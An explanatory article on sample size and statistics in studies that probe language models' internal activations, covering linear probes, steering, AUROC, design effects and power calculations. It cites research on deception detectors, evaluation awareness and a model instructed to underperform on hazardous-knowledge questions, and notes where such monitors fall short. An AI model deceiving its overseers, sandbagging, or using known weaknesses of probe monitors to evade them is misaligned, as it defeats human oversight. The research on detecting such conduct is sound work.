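# Small samples and single models in studies of language models' internal signals

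## What a study of internal signals measures, and why such studies are small

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes many intermediate numbers that the user never sees. An *internal signal* is a quantity that researchers compute from those numbers and claim tracks some property of the model's behaviour or situation, such as whether a statement it is writing is false, whether it is about to refuse a request, or whether its prompt resembles a safety test. Studies of such signals often use only a few dozen to a few hundred labelled examples and a single model.

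Researchers study a model's internal signals because its answers can be unreliable. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), five models gave yes-or-no answers about the security of 152 samples of Python code and were right 49 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. A simple classifier trained on the same models' internal numbers was right 72 to 77% of the time. The classifier had trained on samples from the same source, while the models answered without that training, which may explain some of the gap. The motive is stronger for deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) cite the common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would behave almost exactly like an honest model, so researchers would have to look for deception in its internal signals.

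### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At every token position, a transformer carries a vector, a list of numbers that begins as a numerical code for the token (its embedding). Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual stream*. One part of each layer, attention, moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the last token can contain information from the whole prompt.

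The *activation* at a given layer and token is the vector the model has computed at that point. According to Elhage and colleagues, this vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 50 tokens yields 1,600 vectors, or about 6.5 million numbers. A researcher who keeps one layer and one token still has 4,096 measurements per prompt, and perhaps 200 prompts. Statisticians call data *high-dimensional* when it has about as many features as observations, or more. Many classical methods become unstable on such data, and Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, warn that even a method that estimates well on it may give invalid measures of uncertainty.

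### Reading a property with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a language model's activations to predict a label, without changing the model. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, the most studied form is the linear probe, which is logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token.

To train one, the researcher runs labelled examples through the model and saves the activation $x$ for each. Logistic regression then looks for a weight for every number in the activation, plus a constant $b$, such that

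$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for the positive examples and close to 0 for the negative ones. A penalty on large weights usually restrains the fit. Afterwards the researcher scores examples that played no part in the training.

Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and training the probe to detect deception had produced the weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 and the constant −0.2. Prompt A has the activation (2.0, 0.4, 1.0). Its sum is 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.5, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.82. Prompt B has the activation (0.5, 1.6, 0.0), which gives a sum of 0.4 − 0.8 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.6 and a probability of 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags A but not B.

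The choice of tokens affects what a probe measures. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built pairs of conversations that open with different instructions. One tells the model that it is an honest assistant, and the other that it is a deceptive one. The assistant then begins the same true statement in both, such as one about Pluto's reclassification. They probed only the tokens of the statement. If they had included the instruction, the probe could have identified the label from the word "deceptive".

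### Finding a direction, and testing whether it does anything

A second way to read a property needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other to get a *direction*, a single vector in activation space. If the deceptive examples average (1.8, 0.5, 0.9) and the honest ones (0.6, 1.4, 0.3), the difference-of-means direction is (1.2, −0.9, 0.6). To score an activation, the researcher multiplies it by the direction, number by number, and adds the products. Prompt A scores 2.64 and prompt B scores −0.84. Bajwa and Poesio point out that when examples are paired, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share.

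A good score shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the activations. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and *ablation* removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction. Adding the direction above once to prompt B's activation gives (1.7, 0.7, 0.6) and raises the logistic probe's output from 0.35 to 0.73. That increase follows from arithmetic alone, so researchers must also check whether the model's text changes, and whether it changes more than it does under a random vector of equal length, the control that *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses.

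Changing an internal signal sometimes changes the model's behavior. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating one direction built from eleven kinds of refusal suppressed refusal broadly, across categories and models. In other cases, the signal is readable but steering with it has little effect. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) had a direction that separated test prompts from real-use prompts fairly well in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They then instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, whereas adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in deployment recovered 83%.

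### From image classifiers to safety monitors

Linear probes were first used on image-recognition networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to each layer of two such networks, comparing the probes to thermometers placed at many points, and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. They also warned that a probe with too many features could fit anything, which would make its readings meaningless. According to Bajwa and Poesio, in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell applied the technique to the truth of statements in language models, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes failed even on negation. Directions in models' activations also came into common use that year. Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, took a steering vector from a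 single pair of prompts; Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the difference of means as a probe for truth; and Panickssery and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. By 2025 researchers were training probes for strategic deception, high-stakes conversations and awareness of being tested. Work in 2026 has extended to sabotage and agents that use tools, and to larger probes, including a small transformer in *Telling FIBS* that works across tokens and layers.

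### The numbers such studies report

*Accuracy* is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare. If 10 of 100 prompts are deceptive, a probe that labels every prompt honest has an accuracy of 90%. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the accuracies on each class. For that probe it is 50%, the same as chance. A probe that correctly classifies 8 of the 10 deceptive prompts and 72 of the 90 honest ones scores 80% on both measures.

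Both depend on where the researcher sets the threshold, but the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. If two deceptive prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the deceptive prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positives when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the threshold was set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%.

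Any such figure would have come out differently on another draw of prompts. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy of 0.80 on 100 independent prompts, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated studies, and here it runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. With the same accuracy on 25 prompts, the standard error doubles and the interval widens to about 0.64 to 0.96.

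The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no relation existed. A score of 15 out of 20 has a p-value of 0.02, because a fair coin would do at least that well about once in 50 tries. *Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. With 20 prompts and the customary cut-off of 0.05, a probe needs at least 15 correct answers to count as better than chance. A probe whose true accuracy is 70% will reach that score only 42% of the time, so the study would miss a real signal more often than not.

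An *effect size* measures how large a difference is, in units that do not depend on the number of examples. If deceptive prompts score one point higher on a probe, on average, than honest ones, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the standardised difference is 0.8. If the scores are bell-shaped, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71.

### Which model is "the model"

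A *base model* is the pretrained network from which all the variants in a study derive. Training it further on narrower data, which is called fine-tuning, produces a *fine-tuned variant*. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only model in Bajwa and Poesio's study, is a version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama that Meta tuned to follow instructions. A *seed* is the random starting point of a training run. Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds end up with different weights. A *model family* is a set of models that one developer builds to a similar design, usually in several sizes.

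"Seed" has another use that can make a study seem larger than it is. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) ran probes on one Llama and one Gemma model, with ten seeds for each. The seeds changed how the data was split, but each model stayed the same. The paper also covers six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which are different networks.

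### Why the samples stay small

Developers hope that the behaviour of most concern will be rare, in which case a monitor might have thousands of examples of good conduct and only a handful of bad. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this situation by training probes on 1 to 10 positive examples. Using all the available negatives (1,750 in a spam task and 340 in an honesty task) raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. However, spam is an easy concept, and the scarcity was artificial. The researchers also had a language model write extra positives. Doubling the set this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but expanding it to ten or twenty times its original size lowered performance, apparently because the probes had begun to learn the writing model's style.

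Reliable labels are harder to get than large numbers of examples. Smith and colleagues discuss a case from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, in which the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a lie, but added stage directions describing its ramrod posture and steady voice. Under the benchmark's rules, this reply is dishonest. Smith and colleagues suspect the model was only writing fiction, and they argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently call strategic deception. Each label therefore requires judgement from people or another model. Model judges are cheap, but they need checking. Bajwa and Poesio scored their steered text with a single model judge and say they did not measure its agreement with human raters.

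When misbehaviour is rare, researchers can deliberately train a model to produce it. Each such model needs its own data, training run and check that the training worked. The check is necessary because the training can fail. Smith and colleagues cite work in which training on invented documents only sometimes implanted the intended false belief. A model trained to lie on cue may also have acquired a reflex with no intent behind it.

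Finally, developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights closed, and outside researchers can't record activations without them. *AgentDecept* works around this by replaying transcripts of Gemini agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The 0.979 above therefore reflects what GLM's activations contain when it processes Gemini's text, which may be useful for monitoring but doesn't measure Gemini's own activations.

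### Four levels of sampling

A study of internal signals draws a sample at several levels at once. Bajwa and Poesio's tests for deception make a convenient case:

| Level | Number in the study | What a larger number would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 742 in the larger test set, 54 in the smaller | How well the probe does on these scenarios |
| Scenarios | 371 and 27 | Whether it does as well on new scenarios of the same kind |
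| Datasets | 2 for testing, besides the training data | Whether it survives another way of eliciting deception |
| Models | 1 | Whether other models carry the same signal |

Each scenario supplies one honest and one deceptive example, so the 742 examples cover 371 separate situations. Changing the dataset mattered far more than either count. The best probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the training kind and 0.992 on the smaller test set, where, as in training, only the opening instruction distinguishes honest from deceptive examples. The best AUROC on the larger test set, where the answers themselves differ, was 0.706, a drop that more examples of the training kind would not have revealed.

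Suppose a probe's true accuracy varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a researcher tests it on 100 prompts from one dataset, with a standard error of 0.04. As an estimate of the probe's average accuracy across datasets, the result has an error of √(0.10² + 0.04²), or about 0.108. Testing 10,000 prompts from the same dataset reduces the error to about 0.100, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.10.

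Testing extra models is also no substitute for testing extra datasets. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) repeated one analysis on Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters. On the kinds of data used in fitting, the mean AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.859 to 0.869. On kinds of data left out, it went from 0.728 to 0.761 to 0.758, so the shortfall was about as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. Similarly, a low p-value from one model gives no information about other models. Nguyen and colleagues' direction had an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.517 for random directions, with p below 0.0001. That all but rules out luck in the draw of prompts, but the study tested only one model.

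## Stating the claim and counting the independent cases

When a probe works on a set of examples, the narrowest claim a researcher can make is that the signal is readable in those examples, and the widest is that it is readable in language models generally. Each claim requires sampling a different kind of thing. Statisticians call the thing to sample and count the *unit of replication*.

| The signal is readable in... | Unit to count | What does not raise the count |
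|---|---|---|
| these examples | None, since the claim only describes them | – |
| new examples from the same source | Unrelated examples, or groups of related ones | More answers to the same prompt |
| new scenarios or datasets | Scenarios, or datasets | More examples from the ones already in use |
| other variants of the same base model | Fine-tuned variants | More prompts for the same variant |
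| other models | Separately pretrained models | More variants of one base model |

The same data can be a large sample for one claim and a small one for another. Suppose a researcher writes 16 scenarios and 50 paraphrases of each. She has 800 cases for a claim about further paraphrases of those scenarios, but only 16 for a claim about new scenarios. "The probe detects deception" is a claim of the second kind, so citing 800 cases would overstate the evidence for it. Similarly, ten fine-tuned variants of one base model share most of their training, so they are related cases, much like ten paraphrases of one scenario.

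### What related examples are worth

If a probe misreads a prompt, it will probably misread a paraphrase of that prompt too, so the second result adds little to the first. The *intraclass correlation*, $r$, measures how similar the results are within a group, such as a set of paraphrases of one prompt. It is the share of the total variance in the results that lies between groups. At $r = 0$, two results from the same group are no more alike than two from different groups, and at $r = 1$, all the results in a group are the same.

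The correlation $r$ is between results, such as whether the probe was right, not between the wordings of the prompts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of several texts by one writer, whose style may make all of them easy or hard to classify. A researcher therefore can't determine $r$ by reading the prompts and has to estimate it from data.

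With $m$ examples in each group, the variance of an average grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the *design effect*:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)r$$

Dividing the number of examples by $D$ gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent examples that would give the same precision. Confidence intervals widen by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a design effect of 3.4 for 25 prompts from each template and $r = 0.1$, which leaves about 29% of the nominal sample.

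If a study collects 2,560 responses from 16 scenarios, 160 from each, and $r$ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 159 × 0.2 = 32.8, and the effective sample size is 2,560 / 32.8, or about 78. Collecting more responses per scenario would barely increase it. With $k$ scenarios and $m$ responses from each, the effective sample size is $km / (1 + (m-1)r)$, which approaches $k/r$ as $m$ grows. Here that limit is 16 / 0.2 = 80.

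| Scenarios | Responses per scenario | Total responses | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 4 | 64 |
| 16 | 160 | 2,560 | 32.8 | 78 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 25,600 | 320.8 | 79.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 512 | 4 | 128 |
| 256 | 10 | 2,560 | 2.8 | 914 |

The first 256 responses are equivalent to 64 independent ones, and the next 2,304 add only 14. Doubling the number of scenarios adds far more. These figures depend on the assumed $r$. If it were 0.05, the 2,560 responses would be equivalent to 286 independent ones, and if it were 0.5, to 32.

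A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, used 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers had an effective sample size of 407. The correction can also be negligible. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined data from Arena, where people compare the answers of different models. Prompts there almost never repeat, and allowing for correlation within a prompt left the typical standard error unchanged.

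### Two unsafe actions in 2,560 responses

The layout of 2,560 responses from 16 scenarios comes from *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers gave models access to software tools and sent them harmful requests, such as excluding job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. A response counted as unsafe if it proposed a valid tool call that advanced the request, even if the accompanying text refused. The researchers trained a probe at every layer to predict unsafe responses from the activation at the last prompt token. To choose a layer for steering, they scored these probes on 16 scenarios, each in five languages with 32 sampled responses per language. Some scenarios were closely related, so the 16 fell into 11 families.

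Qwen3.5-9B's best probe had a higher balanced accuracy than those for Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but less evidence to support it. The probe scored 96.91%, but the model produced only two unsafe responses out of 2,560, both from one family. Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B produced 318 and 1,715 unsafe responses, and their best probes scored 85.29% and 73.66%.

The evidence for Qwen is even thinner because the probe had only 80 distinct inputs. It runs on the prompt before the model has written anything, so all 32 responses to a prompt share one activation and receive one prediction. The published percentages fit a probe that flagged five prompts, which would account for 160 responses, two unsafe and 158 safe. The probe would then be right on 100% of the unsafe class and 93.82% of the safe class, for a balanced accuracy of 96.91%. There are also five languages, so the probe may have flagged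 a single scenario in all its translations. If both unsafe responses came from the same prompt, a different prediction on that prompt would have pushed the balanced accuracy below 50%.

Bonás and colleagues kept each family, with its translations and repeated responses, on one side of every data split, and they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families. In 3,491 of 10,000 resamples, the family with the unsafe responses was absent and balanced accuracy was undefined. This is close to the expected share, because 11 draws with replacement from 11 families miss a given family with probability $(10/11)^{11}$, or 0.35. The other resamples all contain that family, and Bonás and colleagues warn that even a narrow interval computed from them is limited evidence about the chosen layer.

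The researchers used the layer anyway. On separate test scenarios, steering there raised Qwen's unsafe responses from 0 of 800 to 609 of 796. The layer was evidently a good place to change the model's behaviour, but this result doesn't support using 96.91% as a measure of how well the probe predicts unsafe responses to new requests.

### Clustered standard errors

A researcher who already has results doesn't need to assume a value for $r$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that takes the correlation from the data. Write $s_{ic}$ for result $i$ in group $c$, $\bar{s}$ for the overall mean and $n$ for the number of results. Then

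$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{ic}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within each group before squaring. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel, but deviations that tend to have the same sign accumulate and increase the standard error.

Suppose a probe classifies 80 of 100 responses correctly, and the responces come from ten scenarios with ten responses each. Treating the responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.04. Now suppose the scenarios have 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 2 correct classifications. The average is 8, so the differences from it are 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, −1, −3 and −6. Their squares add up to 64, so the standard error clustered by scenario is √64 / 100 = 0.08, the same as for 25 independent responses. Even 0.08 is probably too small, because clustering tends to understate the error with as few as ten groups.

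When Miller applied the method to DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The MGSM result is the most relevant to *PRISM*, because MGSM consists of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62, which implies a design effect of about 3.5. The 2,500 questions were therefore equivalent to roughly 700 independent ones, and the correlation between translations of the same question was about 0.28. Miller suggests that researchers report the number of groups beside the number of questions.

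Resampling whole families has a similar effect. Under steering, 609 of 796 responses were unsafe. Treating every response as independent gives an interval from 73.6% to 79.5%. Bonás and colleagues resample families instead and report an interval from 68.4% to 81.2%, about as wide as 170 independent responses would give.

Grouping can also improve precision. When researchers compare steered with unsteered output, or one model with another, on the same prompts, the effect of a prompt that raises both rates cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* therefore leaves the design effect out of its comparisons between models, because the correction would go in the wrong direction. The differences may still cluster, for example if steering works in some scenarios and fails in others, and Miller gives a version of the formula for that case.

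### Test items are a sample too

Psychologists met the same problem decades ago. Experiments on language often tested many people on a short list of words, and the analysis treated the people as a sample from a larger population but the words as a fixed effect, meaning that only the tested words were of interest. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases false positives were at least ten times as common as intended. With an intended rate of 5%, at least half of all studies of a nonexistent effect would appear to find one in those cases.

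Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found that treating stimuli as fixed was still widespread in brain imaging. They imagine two titles for one paper. The first states that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". The second states that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second, but it requires an analysis that allows responses to vary from word to word. Of 100 randomly selected imaging experiments, 63 needed such an analysis, and they knew of no primary study that had used one with both participants and stimuli as samples. When they reanalysed existing data, the usual test statistics were inflated by 50 to 200% in most datasets.

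In their simulations, the inflation was worst with many participants and few stimuli. With 64 participants, 16 stimuli and moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for that variation reduced the standardised effect by 67% on average. With 16 participants and 64 stimuli, the reduction was 17%. Adding participants made the problem worse because it increased the apparent precision while the stimuli stayed the same. A study that runs six language models on the same few scenarios risks a similar error, because agreement among the models may reflect a peculiarity of those scenarios. Westfall and colleagues point out that the standard analysis becomes correct if every participant sees a different set of stimuli, which suggests spreading a fixed number of responses across many scenarios, with few responses to each.

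Tal Yarkoni, one of the three, later extended the argument in *The generalizability crisis* (2020) to tasks, research sites and anything else that researchers mean to generalise over. In a probing study, that could include the prompt template and the model that judges the responses. When Bonás and colleagues had Claude and Grok label the same 952 responses from Llama-3.1-70B, the two disagreed on 59% of them. Depending on the judge, steering reduced unsafe behaviour by as little as 12 or as much as 39 percentage points. Few studies have the resources to sample judges as well as scenarios and models. A researcher can instead use one judge throughout and restrict the claim to responses that this judge labels unsafe.

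### Tokens, repeated answers and repeated labels

Counting tokens as independent cases can greatly inflate a sample. At a single layer, 20 responses of 200 tokens supply 4,000 rows of data. But all the tokens in a response usually share one label, and attention makes their activations share information. If we assume that results within a response correlate at 0.5, the 4,000 tokens are equivalent to about 40 independent ones. Splitting the tokens at random would also put parts of the same response into both training and test data. Grouping cross-validation by response prevents this.

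Repeated answers to one prompt help estimate how often the model misbehaves on that prompt, but they are of little use for predicting its behaviour on others, because misbehaviour can be concentrated in a few prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's tests of Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a refusal. One of the four disrupted the model in about half of the responses sampled for that prompt.

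Miller advises averaging the answers to each prompt first and then computing the standard error across prompts. If the prompts' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per prompt reduce the variance by a third compared with one, and four reduce it by half. Adding more answers cannot reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from differences between prompts.

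Asking a model judge for the same label several times helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times, and the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. By the paper's extrapolation, twenty ratings would raise one model's figure from 1.116 to 1.123.

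## Choosing how many examples to collect

A researcher can use standard formulas to work out in advance how many test examples a probing study needs to measure a probe's performance with a given precision. The number of training examples affects how good the probe is, and usually has to be chosen by trying several training set sizes. The numbers below count independent examples, so for related examples they refer to the effective sample size.

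### How precise the test score will be

An accuracy of $p$ on $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. To plan a study, the researcher picks a half-width $h$ and solves for $n$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}$$

If a researcher expects an accuracy of about 80%, she needs 62 examples for a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 10 percentage points, 246 for 5 points, and 1,537 for 2 points. Halving the width takes about four times as many examples.

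Balanced accuracy averages a probe's accuracy on two classes, so its standard error is half the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For a probe that is right on 8 of 10 deceptive prompts and 72 of 90 honest ones, the standard error is ½ × √(0.16/10 + 0.16/90), or 0.067. The standard error of its plain accuracy is 0.04. Nearly all of the 0.067 comes from the ten deceptive prompts.

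For an AUROC of $A$, researchers commonly use a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples,

$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. The AUROC is an average over all pairs of a positive and a negative example. With 25 of each there are 625 pairs, but every example appears in 25 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ correct for this. The first approximates the probability that two random positives both score above the same negative, and the second the probability that one positive scores above two random negatives.

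For an AUROC of 0.75, $Q_1$ is 0.600, $Q_2$ is 0.643 and $A^2$ is 0.5625. With 25 examples per class the numerator is 0.1875 + 24 × 0.0375 + 24 × 0.0804 = 3.02. Dividing by 625 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.069.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.069 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.034 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.024 | 0.05 |
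| 10 | 10 | 0.112 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.18 |

A test with 25 examples per class therefore can't distinguish a mediocre probe, at 0.65, from a fairly good one, at 0.85. When misbehaviour is rare, as in the last two rows, adding 990 negatives to a test with ten positives and ten negatives barely narrows the interval. The resulting 1,010 examples give a less precise estimate than 50 split evenly between the classes.

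The formula agrees well with published intervals. One of the deception probes that Bajwa and Poesio trained had an AUROC of 0.818 on their smaller test set, with 27 examples per class, and 0.554 on the larger one, with 371. They bootstrapped the intervals, resampling the examples many times and recalculating the score each time, and got 0.70 to 0.93 and 0.51 to 0.60. The formula gives the same limits to two decimals.

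Both methods are unreliable near a perfect score. For an AUROC of 0.95 with 25 examples per class, the formula's upper limit is 1.01, which is impossible. The bootstrap interval, in contrast, can be too narrow. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's probes separated the held-out examples perfectly, and the published interval for each runs from 1.00 to 1.00, because every resample of perfectly separated data is also perfectly separated. That test set came from about 61 facts. If we match each deceptive example with one honest example, we have 61 independent comparisons, all correct, and a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 0.95. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* follows a more cautious rule of reporting a perfect score as a one-sided limit of this kind instead of as 1.0.

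### Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate

Developers who plan to use a probe as a monitor often care about its true-positive rate when false positives are limited to 1%. With $n$ negatives, the measured false-positive rate can only move in steps of $1/n$. With 27 negatives, it can be 0%, 3.7%, 7.4% and so on, but not 1%. Bajwa and Poesio leave this measure blank for every test set with fewer than 100 negatives, describing the 1% rate as unreachable.

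Just over 100 negatives are enough to compute a result, but not a reliable one. With 100, the threshold depends on the two highest-scoring negatives, and replacing either one could change it a lot. Even if the researcher fixes the threshold beforehand, one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Ten false alarms in 1,000 narrow that range to between 0.5% and 1.8%.

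Bajwa and Poesio's larger test set has 371 honest answers, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows three. Two of their probes had almost identical AUROCs on this set, 0.654 and 0.657, but at this limit they caught 1.6% and 4.9% of the deceptive answers, or 6 and 18 out of 371. Both thresholds depend on a few unusual honest answers, so the threefold difference is weak evidence that the second probe is better at separating the highest-scoring answers. A study with a few hundred examples can report the share caught at 1% with an interval, or use a looser limit such as 5%.

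### Comparing two methods on the same examples

A probe's score means little without something to compare it with, and comparisons need their own calculation. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a probe on activations beats a classifier that sees only the text. If she runs both on the same examples and analyses the difference on each, a formula from Miller gives the number of examples she needs:

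$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

- $\delta$ is the smallest difference the study should be able to detect.
- $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false positive. At 5%, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96.
- $\beta$ is the accepted risk of missing a difference of size $\delta$. For 80% power it is 20%, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. With these two customary choices, the squared sum is 7.85.
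- $\omega^2$ is the variance, across examples, of the difference between the two methods' expected scores. It is small when the methods find the same examples easy.
- $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each method's score varies when it repeats the same example, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of repetitions.

A trained probe always gives the same output for the same activation, so the $\sigma$ terms are zero. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, $\omega^2$ equals the share of examples on which exactly one method is right, minus $\delta^2$. Suppose the researcher expects 80% accuracy from the probe and 75% from the text classifier, with exactly one of them right on 20% of examples. Then $\omega^2$ is 0.20 − 0.0025 = 0.1975, and $n$ is 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620. With a separate test set for each method, she would need about 1,090 examples in each.

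| Examples on which exactly one method is right | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 306 | 71 |
| 20% | 620 | 149 |
| 30% | 934 | 228 |

The same formula also gives the smallest difference that a study of a given size can detect. With 100 examples and 20% disagreement, that difference is about 12 points at 80% power, so the study has little chance of showing that a probe is 5 points better than a baseline.

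In Miller's example, a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points between two models, and he concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. He assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. These assumptions give $\omega^2$ = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, but he mistakenly uses 1/9. The formula itself is unaffected, and with the correct value it gives 727 questions.

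The $\sigma$ terms matter when a study samples text from the model, for instance to measure the effect of steering. With 198 questions, $\omega^2$ of 1/9 and $\sigma^2$ of 1/6 for each model, Miller calculates that sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Researchers in language processing long skipped power calculations. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) compared the improvements that papers claimed on GLUE, then a popular set of language-understanding tests, with the improvements each test could detect with 80% power.

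| Test | Size | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

The three smallest tests were too small for the comparisons people were making with them, but the larger ones were mostly adequate. Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements had adequate power, and that about 51% would have been significant if tested. Significant results from underpowered studies also tend to exaggerate the true effect.

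Probing studies that split their data by topic can run into the same problem. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* required in advance that its direction beat the best of several trivial baselines in at least 12 of 20 regulatory domains, and the direction did so in 11. The domains' test sets ranged from 16 to 100 pairs. In the smallest domain, the direction scored 0.875 and the best baseline scored 0.887. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, the confidence interval for a score of 0.875 on 16 examples per class has a half-width of 0.13. A domain of that size could pass only if the direction had a very large advantage, so the count of 11 partly reflects the distribution of examples across domains.

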